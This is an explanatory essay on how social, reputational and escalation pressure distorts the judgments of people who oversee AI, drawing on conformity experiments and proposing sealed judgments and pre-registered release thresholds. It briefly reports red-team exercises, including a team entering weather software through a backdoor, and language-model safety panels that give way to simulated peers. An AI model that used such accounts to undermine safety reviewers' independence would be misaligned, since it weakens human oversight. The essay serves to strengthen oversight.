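# Social pressure on the people who oversee AI, and how to protect their judgment

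## Who oversees AI systems and what social pressure does to their judgments

AI developers depend on human judgment at many points between training a model and releasing it. People compare the model's answers, attack it to find faults, assess the evidence about its risks and decide whether to release it. An overseer is anyone whose judgment helps to train, test, approve or stop an AI system. Most overseers work in or for an organisation with a commercial interest in finishing the model, among colleagues whose opinions they hear and managers who control their pay. Social pressure is the effect these people have on what an overseer concludes or reports. It can make a weak safety case look well supported, because several people seem to have reached the same view independently when one person reached it and the others followed.

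### From training to release

Developers publish a "system card" alongside a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes how each kind of overseer checked that model.

Raters are people whom companies pay to label or compare AI outputs. Anthropic engages them through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and for "preference selection" (choosing the better of several answers). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses choices like these to train a model towards the answers that raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some of the many decisions the developer must make beforehand: whether raters give a yes or no, a ranking or free text, whether the developer checks their answers against each other's or against its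 own staff's, and whether it averages out their disagreements.

Red-teamers attack a model to find harmful behaviour before others do. Some of Anthropic's crowd workers also do this, as adversarial testing, so one person can hold both roles. Anthropic used specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to test for the gravest risks. They tried to develop catastrophic weapons scenarios with the model's help, then scored that help from 0 (nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The specialists disagreed, with two chemistry experts judging the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is level 3 on the scale, and a third giving it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2.

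A safety reviewer assesses the evidence about a model's risks and gives a written opinion, often on whether the model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. One of Anthropic's thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons is whether the model could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, but said it was somewhat uncertain in its view of these risks. OpenAI has a comparable threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach its "Critical" level by finding and building working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone has to judge what counts as "many" and "hardened", and other people's wishes can influence any judgment that test scores don't settle.

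Evaluators from outside the developer take part in both testing and review. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, tested Mythos 5.1, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from automated AI research.

The release committee decides, or advises on, whether to release a model. Companies organise this step differently. Anthropic reports that input from external evaluators contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. The decision can also cover who may use the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and kept Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

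A committee works largely from what raters, red-teamers and reviewers wrote down. If it reads that eight experts found little danger, it cannot tell from that whether all eight reached the view separately or one did and the other seven agreed.

### Kinds of social pressure

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of social influence, and most later work relies on this distinction. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". A safety reviewer who thought a model harmless, and then hears that two virologists found it useful for weapons work, may raise her estimate of the danger because the virologists probably know something she does not. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, through their approval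 and disapproval. The reviewer still thinks the model dangerous, but she writes "moderate concern" because everyone else did and she does not want to be the only one who disagrees. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two kinds of influence commonly occur together. Conformity means moving one's stated judgment towards that of a group for either reason, as many students did in Solomon Asch's experiments after hearing others misjudge the length of a line.

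Reputational pressure is the expectation that a judgment will help or harm one's standing, career or contracts, and it can arise without a group. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes raters in the Global South who suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants" under the threat of non-payment. For salaried staff, a hint can be enough to create this pressure. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming work in China. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss suggested letting the defending "blue team" win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

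Escalation is pressure that builds over time through repeated requests, appeals to superiors or growing commitment to a launch. Another of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a red team that tested weather-prediction software. The team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. Leaders at first thought they might use the team's invented disaster reports for social media promotion. Then they ordered the team to stop the attacks, and later various leaders told the team its approach was "unsustainable". The team turned off the monitoring features that the attacks required, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

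### Changed beliefs, changed statements and other causes of error

According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion. Normative influence can leave the opinion unchanged, even as people, in Deutsch and Gerard's words, "say things which one disbelieves". Both can produce the same signed form with a lower risk rating, but they call for different remedies. If the reviewer changed only what they said, asking them privately may still reveal what they believe. If they changed their mind, asking privately is too late, and the only trace of their original judgment is whatever they wrote down before hearing the others.

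Overseers also make mistakes without social pressure. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), raters who checked AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work. Raters also differ in how consistently they apply their own standards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the less consistent half of its raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Poor instructions cause mistakes too. If a guideline doesn't say whether a dangerous fact from a school textbook counts as harmful, raters will disagree or all make the same mistake, even if they never discuss it.

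Rest or a better guideline may correct errors caused by fatigue or unclear instructions, but may do nothing for a reviewer who fears losing a contract. In practice, these causes overlap. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), on the mental health of red-teamers, identifies insecure contracts and a lack of open discussion, possibly due to non-disclosure agreements, as obstacles to safer working conditions. Insecure contracts also give a tired red-teamer a reason not to displease the client.

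A reviewer should change her rating when she sees good evidence, such as a log from a colleague in which the model plainly gave working instructions for a weapon. A procedure that stopped her would do more harm than the pressure it kept out. A rough way to tell ordinary persuasion from social influence is to ask whether she would have made the same change if the log had reached her without a name on it, or whether she was swayed by the sender's seniority or the number of people who already agreed. The test is rough because the number of people who agree is also evidence if they reached their views separately.

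### The value of independent judgments

How much evidence several agreeing people provide can be worked out. Suppose n reviewers estimate the same quantity, say a model's usefulness to a weapons-maker on the 0-to-4 scale. Each estimate misses the truth by a random error with mean zero and variance s², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms equal to s² and n(n − 1) terms equal to rs², one for every ordered pair of reviewers. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean judgment:

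s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

When r is zero this is s²/n, the familiar gain from averaging. When r is positive, one can ask how many fully independent reviewers would produce the same variance. Setting the expression equal to s²/m and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Nine reviewers with r = 0.1 are worth 9/1.8 = 5 independent ones. At r = 0.5 they are worth 9/5 = 1.8.

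| Correlation r | Variance of the mean of 9 | Effective number out of 9 | Effective number out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 s² | 9 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 s² | 5 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 s² | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Hiring more people does not solve the problem, as the last column shows. The effective number stays below 1/r however large n becomes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of language models acting as judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

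Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine language models that labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences. It averaged 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, or "effective votes". All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. Kohli's figures for human annotators on this and two similar datasets are higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, though labelling short texts is very different from assessing safety evidence.

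The models in that panel made correlated errors without social pressure between them, so correlated errors do not prove social pressure. People who had the same training or read the same summary of the evidence may also make correlated errors, and social pressure adds to any correlation that already exists.

Reviewers can agree without losing information. If nine reviewers form independent scores, write them down, then meet and all adopt the average, their final scores are identical, but the common score has variance s²/9 because all nine original judgments went into it. If eight of them instead adopt whatever score the first speaker announced, the final scores are again identical, but the variance is s², the same as for a single reviewer. This is herding, which means following earlier speakers or voters instead of one's own evidence. The same would have happened on a smaller scale if the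 chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 had heard two colleagues say 3 and gone along. Anthropic would then have had more consistent scores and no sign that anything needed explaining.

A bias that all reviewers share is worse, because it does not average out at all. If the same amount b shifts every score, the expected squared error of the group's mean is

b² + s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

and adding reviewers, or making them more independent in other respects, leaves b² untouched. Where everyone knows the launch date and shaves half a point off the danger score, the average of nine scores is half a point too low, and so is the average of nine thousand.

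Under social pressure, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the average voter. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six language models judge whether content was safe, first alone and then after a message in which six simulated peers either abstained or asserted the wrong answer. With abstaining peers, the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items and the majority only 43%, so voting helped. With wrong peers, the average model flagged 87.5% and the majority flagged every one. Hu and Qu calculated that fully independent voters with the same individual error rates would have failed just as completely, so correlation between the models was not the cause. The models followed pushes towards "unsafe" far more readily than pushes towards "safe" (about 75% against 17%), but people may not, so the experiment doesn't show which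 way a human panel would lean before a launch. Majority voting can still amplify individual errors in a human panel, because the arithmetic is the same.

### Evidence about AI overseers and evidence from other fields

Few studies have examined AI overseers directly. Ren and colleagues note that little research exists on the organisational side of red-teaming, and their own sample is small. They recruited participants through professional networks and referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Interviews like these can show that pressure occurs and what form it takes, but not how often it occurs or how many findings it suppressed. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Munir and colleagues observed a release committee at work.

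Most measurements of how far pressure shifts judgment therefore come from psychology laboratories, hospitals, audit firms, cockpits and journal peer review. Findings below are labeled by field, and results from language models standing in for reviewers are labeled as such. How well a finding transfers depends on the kind of pressure. Auditors are probably a better guide to reputational pressure than students judging lines in a laboratory, because the students have no career at stake, whereas auditors have paying clients, as do outside evaluators hired by a developer.

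## How far people give way to a group: the experiments

Most of what psychologists know about conformity comes from one experimental design. A person answers an easy question after several others have given the same wrong answer, and the experimenter counts how often the person gives that wrong answer too. Later researchers varied the design to find out what makes people give way, and some replaced the group with strangers' numerical estimates or advice from AI systems. Nearly all the participants were students or online crowd-workers. None was deciding whether to release an AI model, though the crowd-workers' tasks resembled those of people who rate AI outputs.

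### Asch's line experiments

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were accomplices. The real subject sat near the end of the row and heard most of the others answer first. On 12 of the 18 trials, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer, a line at least three quarters of an inch too long or too short. People matching such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects sided with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers.

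About a quarter of Asch's participants never gave way to the majority, while a few did so nearly every time. Asch interviewed everyone afterwards. Some of those who yielded had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", which is informational influence. Others hid their disagreement because they took it as a sign of a defect in themselves. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker but went along anyway, so recognising herding did not protect them from it. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done it. A safety reviewer's sincere assurance that her colleagues didn't sway her is therefore weak evidence that they didn't. Some of those who held out had come to believe the majority was right but thought it their duty to report what they saw.

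Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents, up to 15, made little further difference. Whether the majority was unanimous mattered far more than its size. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's. A dissenter whose answer lay between the majority's and the correct one helped less, cutting the majority's effect by about a third.

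The protection disappeared when the ally changed sides. In one series, an ally answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. When the ally then joined the majority, the subjects yielded about as often as people who had faced a unanimous group throughout. Errors rose less when the ally left for an appointment instead. On a review panel, a dissenter who gives in before the final meeting might therefore weaken the others more than one who misses the meeting.

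### Replications, difficulty and money

Later experiments found somewhat less conformity. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, ranging from 0% to 60%. It was 25% in the experiments that copied Asch's materials and use of accomplices exactly. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s. It was higher in countries where international surveys found that people tend to put the group's goals before their own.

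Ambiguity appears to increase conformity. In the American experiments, Bond and Smith found more conformity when the lines were harder to tell apart because they were closer in length, but the effect was no longer significant when they included other countries. Deutsch and Gerard tested difficulty more directly, by removing the lines about three seconds before anyone answered. Their participants made an average of 2.60 errors when judging from memory and 2.20 with the lines in view. Those who began with the memory trials averaged 5.71 errors over the whole session, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people who have given way once, when they were unsure, give way more readily afterwards.

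In Asch's design a wrong answer has no consequences, so people might give way only because the question doesn't matter. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested this with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Five accomplices gave wrong answers on six of ten line comparisons. Participants who weren't paid for accuracy followed these wrong answers 33% of the time. With one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%, which is still high for a task that people do almost perfectly when nobody misleads them.

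On harder questions, paying people for accuracy may increase conformity. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people answered eyewitness-identification questions alongside two accomplices. A chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on the easy version and raised it on the hard version. This would make sense if people treat the group as a source of information, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't find it alone has good reason to copy. The sample was small, but a later online experiment in which 391 people answered trivia questions also found that payment made participants side with the most popular answer more often. Judging whether a model would help someone make weapons is much more like the hard version.

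Safety reviewers also make judgments that have no correct answer to check against, such as how much risk is acceptable. Franzen and Mader asked their participants five political questions, each after the accomplices had all answered yes or all answered no. When the accomplices favoured more power for trade unions, 72% of participants did too, compared with 29% when the accomplices opposed it. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Intelligence, self-esteem and need for approval did not reliably predict who would conform on the line task, which suggests that a company cannot use a personality test to screen for independent reviewers.

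### Anonymity and a written first answer

In Asch's basic design, a subject who disagreed with the others had to say so in front of them. In a later variation, he let the subject write his answers while the accomplices spoke theirs, and conformity fell. Deutsch and Gerard extended this work with 101 psychology students. Some sat with three accomplices, as in Asch's experiment. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights controlled by the experimenters showed them what the other three had supposedly answered.

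Deutsch and Gerard also had some participants write down their own answer before learning anyone else's. Some wrote on a toy writing pad and wiped it clean after each trial, some wrote on an unsigned sheet of paper that they later threw away, and others signed their sheet and handed it to the experimenter. In another variation, participants wrote nothing down but were told that their group was one of twenty competing and that members of the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. The table gives the average number of times a participant copied the group's error, out of 24 opportunities.

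| What participants did | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet and handed it in | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Wrote nothing down, competed as a group for a prize | not tested | 12.47 |

Anonymity alone cut errors by about a sixth, while having participants write their answers on an unsigned sheet cut them by about three quarters, with or without anonymity. Deutsch and Gerard admitted that they had not made the anonymity clear enough and that many participants did not realise they couldn't be identified, so the experiment probably understates the effect of anonymity. The anonymous participants still made more errors than people judging alone, presumably because they took the others' answers as evidence.

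Errors were a third lower with the erasable pad than without it, even though the pad left no record for anyone else to find. Deutsch and Gerard thought the pad stopped people from misremembering their first impression after they had seen the others' answers. They guessed that the paper sheet worked better because its users felt that someone might read it, even when it was unsigned. A sealed judgment, which a reviewer writes down and locks before seeing anyone else's, combines both effects.

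Each condition had only 11 to 15 participants. The task also favoured commitment, because a person's first answer about the lines was nearly always right. A reviewer's first opinion of a complicated safety case may well be wrong, and commitment to it could then make her ignore a colleague's good argument. Keeping her first judgment on record and letting her add a revised one would reduce that danger.

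Deutsch and Gerard's group prize rewarded accuracy, but participants still copied more than half of the group's errors. Seven of the 15 mentioned, without prompting, an obligation to the other members. In contrast, *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that participants in an estimation task conformed more when they earned money for their own accuracy than when the whole group shared the reward. Deutsch and Gerard compared a group prize with no prize, so they could not separate the effect of the reward from that of belonging to a team. The two experiments show that rewarding accuracy does not guarantee independence, but they give a company little other guidance on how to pay reviewers.

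Bond and Smith's pooled data cast some doubt on whether private answers reduce conformity, since they found no significant difference between experiments where the majority learned the participant's answer and those where it did not. But only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and those differed from the rest in other ways. Deutsch and Gerard varied anonymity within one laboratory and kept the rest of the procedure nearly the same, so their result is better evidence of cause and effect, though it comes from far fewer people. Bond and Smith left out experiments in which participants wrote down an answer first, so their analysis does not test the effect of committing to an answer beforehand.

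### Learning from other people's estimates

Asch's accomplices gave wrong answers on purpose, so listening to them could only make a participant less accurate. Real colleagues usually know something, so listening to them can help. Experiments in which everyone honestly estimates an unknown number can show whether a group becomes more accurate when its members see each other's answers.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw all the estimates, only the average, or nothing. They earned money for estimates close to the truth and nothing for agreeing, so there was little normative pressure to conform. When students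 saw others' estimates, their answers converged and they grew more confident, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so anyone who judged the uncertainty by the spread of answers would have been misled.

Lorenz and colleagues explain the pattern with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

(group mean − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − group mean)²

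The left side is the group's error. The first term on the right is the average error of its members, and the second is their diversity. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must have fallen by the same amount. Seeing the other answers therefore made the students more accurate on average, but it did not make the group as a whole more accurate, because the group's average already contained the information that the students got from one another.

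Suppose four reviewers estimate how many hours of work a model would save an attacker, and the true figure is 100. They say 100, 140, 160 and 200, so their mean is 150. The average squared error is 3,800 and the diversity is 1,300, which leaves a group error of 2,500. Each reviewer then sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, so the estimates become 125, 145, 155 and 175. The average squared error drops to 2,825 and the diversity to 325, but the group error is still 2,500. A committee would see the reviewers agreeing much more closely on a figure that is just as wrong as before.

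Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, obtained a more hopeful result. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, and randomly assigned them to work alone, in a decentralised network where everyone had the same number of connections, or in a centralised network where one person had far more influence than the rest. Exchanging estimates made the group's estimate more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones.

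A group gains from exchanging estimates when its better-informed members are also its more stubborn ones. Among the four reviewers, if the most accurate one stays at 100 while the others move halfway to the mean, the mean falls from 150 to about 144, which is closer to the truth. If she moves to 150 while the others stay put, the mean rises to 162.5. In a centralised group, the outcome depends on who is at the centre. The mean becomes 175 if everyone moves halfway towards the reviewer who said 200, and 125 if they move halfway towards the one who said 100.

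The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Every student in Zurich who saw other people's answers saw either the whole group's answers or their average, so nobody had a privileged position in the network, and network shape alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Lorenz and colleagues found a slight fall in group error, mostly among students who saw the average, but their significance tests only partly supported it. They attributed the fall to the questions, which drew mostly guesses that were too low and a few that were enormous. The enormous guesses pulled the average up, so students who moved towards it happened to move towards the truth.

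Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this kind of skew explains much of the disagreement in the field. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When first estimates fell in a roughly symmetrical bell shape, groups made smaller errors if all members had equal influence. When a few estimates were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because one wild guess can outweigh everyone else's in a plain average. This can happen when a committee estimates expected deaths, but not when it rates danger from 0 to 4, because the scale limits how extreme a score can be. A committee could deal with wild guesses by taking the median of estimates that its members made separately, without giving anyone extra influence. In the Zurich data, the first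 guesses for the murder question had an average of 838 and a median of 170, while the true figure was 198.

The strongest reason to let overseers talk is that they can share their reasons, which these experiments could not test because participants exchanged only numbers. If one of nine red-teamers finds a dangerous answer and they all score separately, her discovery affects only one of the nine scores being averaged. If she shows the others the log, they can correct their scores too. Discussion can also correct an error everyone shares, such as a misreading of the test conditions, which averaging would leave in place. In *New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania press release, Centola recommends that people argue for their views and warns against letting "opinion leaders rule the crowd". Release meetings often have such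 leaders, since the head of the product team is usually present and may speak first.

Discussion can also change people's minds for worse reasons. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi in which 58 people gave an opinion on a local political issue. Only 8% changed it after reading information that contradicted it, while 38% did after a face-to-face discussion. The discussion may have contained better arguments, or people may have found it harder to disagree in person, and the percentages don't show which.

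The case for discussion is compatible with having people seal their own judgments first. In all four experiments that Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed, participants made an estimate alone before they learned anyone else's. The researchers could measure the gains from exchange over these independent answers only because they had a record of them.

### Pressure to agree with an AI system

Overseers increasingly work with AI systems that suggest a label or a risk score. Over-reliance means following such a suggestion when it is wrong. People may do this because they believe the system knows better, which is informational influence, because they want to save effort, or because they know the answer is wrong but feel uncomfortable contradicting it.

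In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) proposed this last cause, which they call normative pressure. An algorithm has no feelings to hurt, but they argue that people hesitate to defy it because an employer or society gives it legitimacy. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers sorted simple images that they could classify perfectly without help, yet substantial percentages followed the AI's wrong recommendations. People reading a hard medical scan might follow an AI because they believe it can see better than they can, but that explanation is less likely for images this easy.

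To test their explanation, Liel and Zalmanson measured how uncomfortable participants felt about disagreeing with the AI, and found that this discomfort partly accounted for the conformity. The evidence is only suggestive, because discomfort may also reflect self-doubt, and trust in the AI or a wish to save effort may also have contributed. Participants followed the AI less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. This is encouraging for safety review, but less so for raters, who may label thousands of items without learning what effect the labels have.

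An overseer may also consult several AI systems at once. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 Japanese crowd-workers make 50 predictions each with advice from one, three or five AIs. The workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each participant answered alone, read the AIs' predictions and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average, and every AI was right 70% of the time. Three AIs improved accuracy over one in the income and dating tasks (from 70.6% to 73.7% for income), but five brought no further gain.

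Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect than their number. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from that of at least two of the three AIs.

| Task | Kept a correct answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a correct answer: one AI dissented | Switched to a correct answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to a correct answer: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
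| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI roughly doubled or tripled the share of correct answers that people stuck to, much as one ally did for Asch's subjects. It also made them reject good advice more often. These effects nearly cancelled out, so when people and AIs disagreed, final accuracy was no higher with a dissenter, and in the income task it was slightly lower. Adding an AI critic to a review tool may therefore make overseers less willing to change their answers without improving their accuracy.

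Much of this switching may have been sensible, because Tsuchiya and Baba let agreement among the AIs arise naturally, and unanimous predictions from the five-AI panels were highly accurate. To look for normative pressure, they checked whether participants who felt more pressure from the AIs also switched more often. One of nine comparisons showed this link, among people predicting reoffending with five AIs. Average ratings of felt pressure stayed below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", but most of the over-reliance in this experiment seems informational. A separate group of 88 participants saw more human-like AIs and felt no more pressure on average.

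A person who overrides an AI system may also fear blame if the override turns out badly. Crowd-workers sorting images for a few dollars have little reason to feel this reputational pressure. A salaried reviewer whose company has officially adopted an AI risk-scoring tool has more reason to feel it, because a mistake is easier to defend if the reviewer followed the tool.

An overseer who trusts the system too much needs to see its error rate, and one who defers to save effort needs more time or fewer items. If an overseer goes along with an answer they know is wrong, it may help for the employer to say plainly that overriding the AI is part of the job. Asking overseers to answer before they see the AI's suggestion at least records what they thought on their own. However, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered first and still gave up many correct answers.

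### Stakes, expertise and colleagues

The error rates in these experiments are a poor estimate of how often safety reviewers give way. Ordinary meetings don't include an accomplice who lies on two trials out of three, and only 15 of Bond and Smith's 133 experiments used participants other than students. The comparisons between conditions probably apply to reviewers better than the error rates do. Unanimity, for instance, weakened people's resistance both in Asch's classroom and on a Japanese crowdsourcing site about seventy years later. Only randomised tests inside reviewers' own organisations can measure how large such effects are among them.

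Higher stakes might make reviewers conform either more or less. Small payments reduced conformity on easy questions, and Liel and Zalmanson's participants resisted the AI more when they thought their decisions mattered. But Baron and colleagues found that higher stakes increased conformity on hard questions. Safety evidence is rarely easy to judge, so a reviewer who is afraid of missing something may listen to her colleagues more.

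Expertise should help people resist group pressure where it gives them good reason to be confident. Deutsch and Gerard's participants gave way less when they could see the lines, and Lorenz and colleagues found that influence had weaker effects on easier questions and among more confident people. An experienced virologist reading a model's answers about viruses may have such confidence. But when she judges whether the model could replace a whole team of specialists, she is guessing about something nobody has observed, and she may be as open to influence as a student.

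The largest gap in this evidence is how people respond to colleagues they will keep working with. Franzen and Mader studied strangers who would never have to work together, and they note that friends might exert more pressure or might make dissent easier. Bond and Smith found little difference between majorities of friends and of strangers, but only ten of their experiments used friends or acquaintances, and one Japanese experiment they describe found much more conformity among friends. None of these groups included a manager who would later decide whether to promote the participant. Deutsch and Gerard more than doubled conformity among anonymous students by offering their group a chance at theatre tickets, a much smaller shared interest than that of a team preparing a launch.

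## Fixing the tests and the decision rule before the results are known

The students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment copied a group's errors much less often once they had written down their own answers. Before testing a model, a developer can take a similar precaution by recording which tests it will run, how it will analyse them and what it will do about each possible result. This is called pre-registration, and medical researchers have done it for more than twenty years. AI developers do part of it. They publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, but keep the freedom to change the tests, the thresholds and the consequences of crossing one.

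### What to record and when to lock it

A useful record settles the points that people would otherwise argue about after seeing the result. The table gives a hypothetical example for an "uplift trial", an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance with better prompts or extra tools.

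| What to record | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help biology graduates plan dangerous laboratory work? |
| Tests | 40 graduates, half with the model and half with only a search engine; two experts score the plans without knowing who used the model |
| Elicitation effort | A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, two weeks of prompt-writing by specialists, and the tools an attacker could get |
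| Analysis | Average score with the model divided by average score without it, with a 90% confidence interval; nobody who took part may be left out |
| Threshold | A ratio of 2 |
| Who decides | A release committee, with its members' names |
| Ambiguous result | If the interval includes 2, the company treats the model as over the threshold and runs a second trial with 160 people |

Small trials often give ambiguous results. Suppose the ratio comes out at 1.7, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.4. A product manager and a safety reviewer could disagree without either saying anything false, because the trial didn't show a doubling but didn't rule one out. Unless they agreed beforehand on what such a result would mean, the more senior of the two will probably prevail.

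The company should lock the record before anyone tests any version of the new model. Developers test "snapshots", copies of the model saved during training, so many of the staff can guess how the final version will do before they test it. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and took all their scores into account, often using the highest. That approach errs towards finding danger. A team can still try out its tests on an older model before locking the record.

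Someone who doesn't report to the head of the launch, such as an internal auditor or an outside evaluator, should hold the dated copy of the tests and decision rule. If the tests are secret, the company can publish a hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later receives the text can recompute the code, which will differ if even one word has changed.

Plans go wrong, so the record also needs a log of deviations. Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason, who asked for it, whether that person had seen any results, and what conclusion the original plan would have led to. Anthropic keeps something like this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of a goal from 19 February 2026, which was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of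 the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme. The entry gives the target date of 1 January 2027, Anthropic's "moderate confidence" of success and the completion date of 6 October 2026. Readers can therefore check whether Anthropic changed the goal, but they still depend on Anthropic's own judgment that it met the goal.

### Arguing before anyone knows whom the answer helps

Suppose a reviewer argues in March that a threshold ratio of 2 is too lenient and should be lowered to 1.5. Nobody knows yet how the model will score, so her colleagues have little reason to see her as an opponent of the launch. If she first makes the argument in June, after the model has scored 1.8, she is asking them to delay a product that is otherwise ready. If the threshold had already been locked at 1.5, she would only have to report that the model exceeded it. Anyone who still wanted to release the model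 would have to propose breaking a rule that everyone signed.

A product team that expects a score of about 1.8 can still push in March for a threshold of 2. Fixing the threshold earlier helps, because forecasts are vaguer then, but it can't keep commercial interests out of the planning. This case for pre-registration is an inference from the conformity experiments and from other fields, since there is no comparable experiment with AI safety reviewers.

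Pre-registration also limits the choice of analysis. Suppose a model really is dangerous, and the team could defend five ways of analysing the trial. It might leave out participants who gave up early, say, or compare medians instead of averages. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of giving a wrongly reassuring result, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.328 = 0.672, or 67%

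A team that tries all five and reports the reassuring one can defend every step it took, and its members may sincerely believe they chose the best analysis. If they had named one analysis in advance, the chance of false reassurance would have been 20%. If they had agreed to run all five and accept reassurance only from three or more, it would have been about 6%. But analyses of the same data tend to go wrong together, so the chance that at least one is falsely reassuring would be between 20% and 67%, and the chance under the three-out-of-five rule would be higher than 6%.

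### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The best-known evidence comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. For the 25 published later, researchers had to name that outcome in a public register beforehand, and only 2 of these trials (8%) found a significant benefit on it. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, some of those researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one.

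Critics object that other things changed at the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less room to do better, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the fall, but nobody randomly assigned trials to register or not. The drop from 57% to 8% is therefore larger than the effect of registration alone.

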